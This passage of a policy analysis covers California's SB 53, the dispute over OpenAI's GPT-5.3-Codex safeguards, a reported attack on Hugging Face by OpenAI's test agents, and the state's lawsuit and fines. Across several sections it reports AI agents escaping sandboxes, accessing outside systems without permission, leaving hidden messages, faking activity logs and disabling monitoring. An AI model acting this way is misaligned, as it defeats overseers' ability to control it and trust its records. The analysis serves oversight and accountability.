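OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the disputed clause requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

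OpenAI did add other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and software that sends suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These protect against criminals who use the model to attack someone. They would not make up for a lack of the disputed safeguards, which protect against the model misbehaving by itself.

The Midas Project read the clause as requiring the safeguards whenever a model was rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI said they were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

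They also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had not, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If the safeguards were indeed missing, OpenAI complied only if it was right about both the framework's wording and the model's autonomy. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards however autonomous the model is. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company would have broken the framework if the model was autonomous and its indirect tests missed this.

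OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no definitive test for that either. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have added the safeguards under either reading. OpenAI might answer that its framework doesn't require equal caution on every question, but this inconsistency still looks like the weakest part of its defence.

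The dispute has not been publicly resolved. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard (Fortune, 2026).

Publication helped expose the possible breach. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, found it in about a week, largely by comparing OpenAI's published framework with what the company said about the new model. But nobody could settle what the clause meant. OpenAI had written it, interpreted it and run the tests that determined whether it applied, and the attorney general was the only outsider who could take the matter to court under SB 53.

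If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading probably wouldn't excuse the company, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements. OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by rewriting the clause before the release, though readers could then have objected to the change.

### What California's reporting rules missed

The attack on Hugging Face left evidence outside OpenAI, on Hugging Face's servers. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its part five days later.

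SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state anything. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, three require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

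Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but probably not all of them. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had given his view, METR published its finding that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger, but it would still be hard to show a higher risk of catastrophe from an attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

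Under this definition, a developer often has to investigate an incident to find out whether it must report it. The developer also makes the initial decision about whether the definition applies, so the state may never hear about a case that the developer wrongly leaves out. Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report serious losses of control whether or not anyone was harmed, and that officials have the power to ask for details afterwards.

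The reporting rule is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so OpenAI could have broken its framework without having an incident to report. More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the wider community. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but that statute could still play a part in the case, because a business practice can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

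The nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created, so Bonta could in principle win it even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. The unfair competition claim depends much more on what the company said. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes (isolated computing environments). He alleges that OpenAI in fact knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

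This is close to how the FTC used privacy policies, judging a company's conduct against its own assurances. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If he means its safety framework, the breach alone would violate SB 53. He instead uses the alleged breach in the complaint's opening to argue that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's later disclosures. It notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Using such admissions in a lawsuit is fair, but it gives developers a reason to publish fewer of them. A law requiring the same disclosures from all developers would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying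 quiet.

Bonta's investigators had trouble getting unpublished information from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta subpoenaed the company in September. He alleges that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit may produce more information, since a judge can order a party to hand over evidence.

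If these allegations are true, a power to demand documents is weaker in practice than it looks in a statute. Bonta's office also needs people who can understand the documents it receives. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

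The complaint about being singled out has some support. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems got into other organisations' systems without permission. This suggests that the technical problem is common, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

### What outsiders find when developers let them in

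The independent reports that OpenAI cites had important limits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They learned a lot about what the agents did but could say little about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

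Anthropic has also given METR access to evidence behind its published reports. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined its own measurements of the model with non-public evidence, including a version of the report with five passages that other readers could not see.

METR also had non-public material when it found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research and development. A reader with only the public text can notice a gap in the argument but can't tell whether unpublished evidence would fill it. METR was better placed to judge, though it depended on what Anthropic chose to share.

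Anthropic has also published some unflattering facts itself. The section headings in Zvi's commentary on the August Risk Report refer to training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and to agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either. A developer that looks for such failures and admits them will seem less safe than one that never looks, unless readers can tell how hard each one looked.

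METR and similar reviewers can help with that, but only where a developer lets them in. They can't demand documents, and a company that dislikes a review can offer less access next time. This gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism, though METR still criticised the February report openly. From 2028, Illinois will legally require developers to undergo an audit.

### What a broken promise costs

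SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, to report an incident or to follow a framework (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The table compares the maximum fines with the revenues of the smallest developer that could count as large under the law and a hypothetical developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
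|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours' revenue | 0.002%, or about 11 minutes' revenue |
| New York, repeat violation, $3 million | 0.6%, or about two days | 0.006%, or about half an hour |
| EU, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Roughly 3%, or 11 days | 3%, or 11 days |

For the larger developer, the European maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's. California's maximum is fixed, so it matters less as a developer's revenue rises, while the European maximum is a percentage of that revenue and rises with it.

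A company's revenue shows whether it can afford a fine, but whether the fine would deter it depends on how the fine compares with what the company gains from breaking the promise. If skipping a test gets a model to market early and earns an extra $20 million, a $1 million fine takes back only a twentieth of the gain, even if the state always detects the violation. If the state detects one violation in ten, the expected fine is $100,000, and the fine would have to be $200 million to offset the gain.

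A court could fine a developer for each violation, but it is unclear how it would count them. A developer that skips the same test on three models might have committed one violation or three. The count matters even more in the lawsuit against OpenAI, where Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, less than the maximum fine for one violation under SB 53. If each of a million misled Californians counted as a violation, it would be $2.5 billion.

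The other remedies Bonta seeks in that lawsuit, an injunction and an order to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, are probably more important. An injunction could stop OpenAI from running certain tests until it improved its security. If that delayed a valuable model by even a few weeks, OpenAI could lose far more than SB 53's maximum fine. An injunction would also hold OpenAI to a promise that it could otherwise revise. However, a judge would need to know what adequate security looks like, and an order that demanded only "reasonable" safeguards could fail as the FTC's order against LabMD did.

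A state can also get binding promises when a company needs something from it. OpenAI needed clearance from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says Bonta signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Community groups had similar leverage over banks that wanted to merge. Such an agreement is better than a framework in one important respect, because the company normally can't rewrite it alone. But companies rarely restructure, and other developers may never need the same permission.

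Large customers, such as government departments or banks, could write similar terms into their contracts. They could require notice if the developer weakens a commitment, a right to see audit results, and a refund if the developer breaks its framework. They wouldn't need to wait for the attorney general to act, but they would have to care enough about the risk to pay for these terms or refuse to buy without them.

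Damage to a developer's reputation may hurt it more than any of these fines, particularly if engineers become reluctant to join. This threat is most effective when one company has clearly behaved worse than its rivals. OpenAI therefore benefits from arguing that every major laboratory faces the same problem, because customers and recruits have less reason to leave if they expect no better elsewhere. That argument would be easier to test if developers published comparable incident counts.

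Whistleblowers mainly increase the chance that a breach comes to light. In the skipped-test example, if employees' reports raised that chance from one in ten to one in two, the fine needed to remove the gain would fall from $200 million to $40 million. That is still 40 times California's maximum, so protecting whistleblowers can't make up for such a small fine. But an employee's evidence can also support a claim for an injunction, and an investigator can use it to decide which documents to demand. This would have helped Bonta, whose subpoenas allegedly produced mostly what OpenAI had already chosen to publish.
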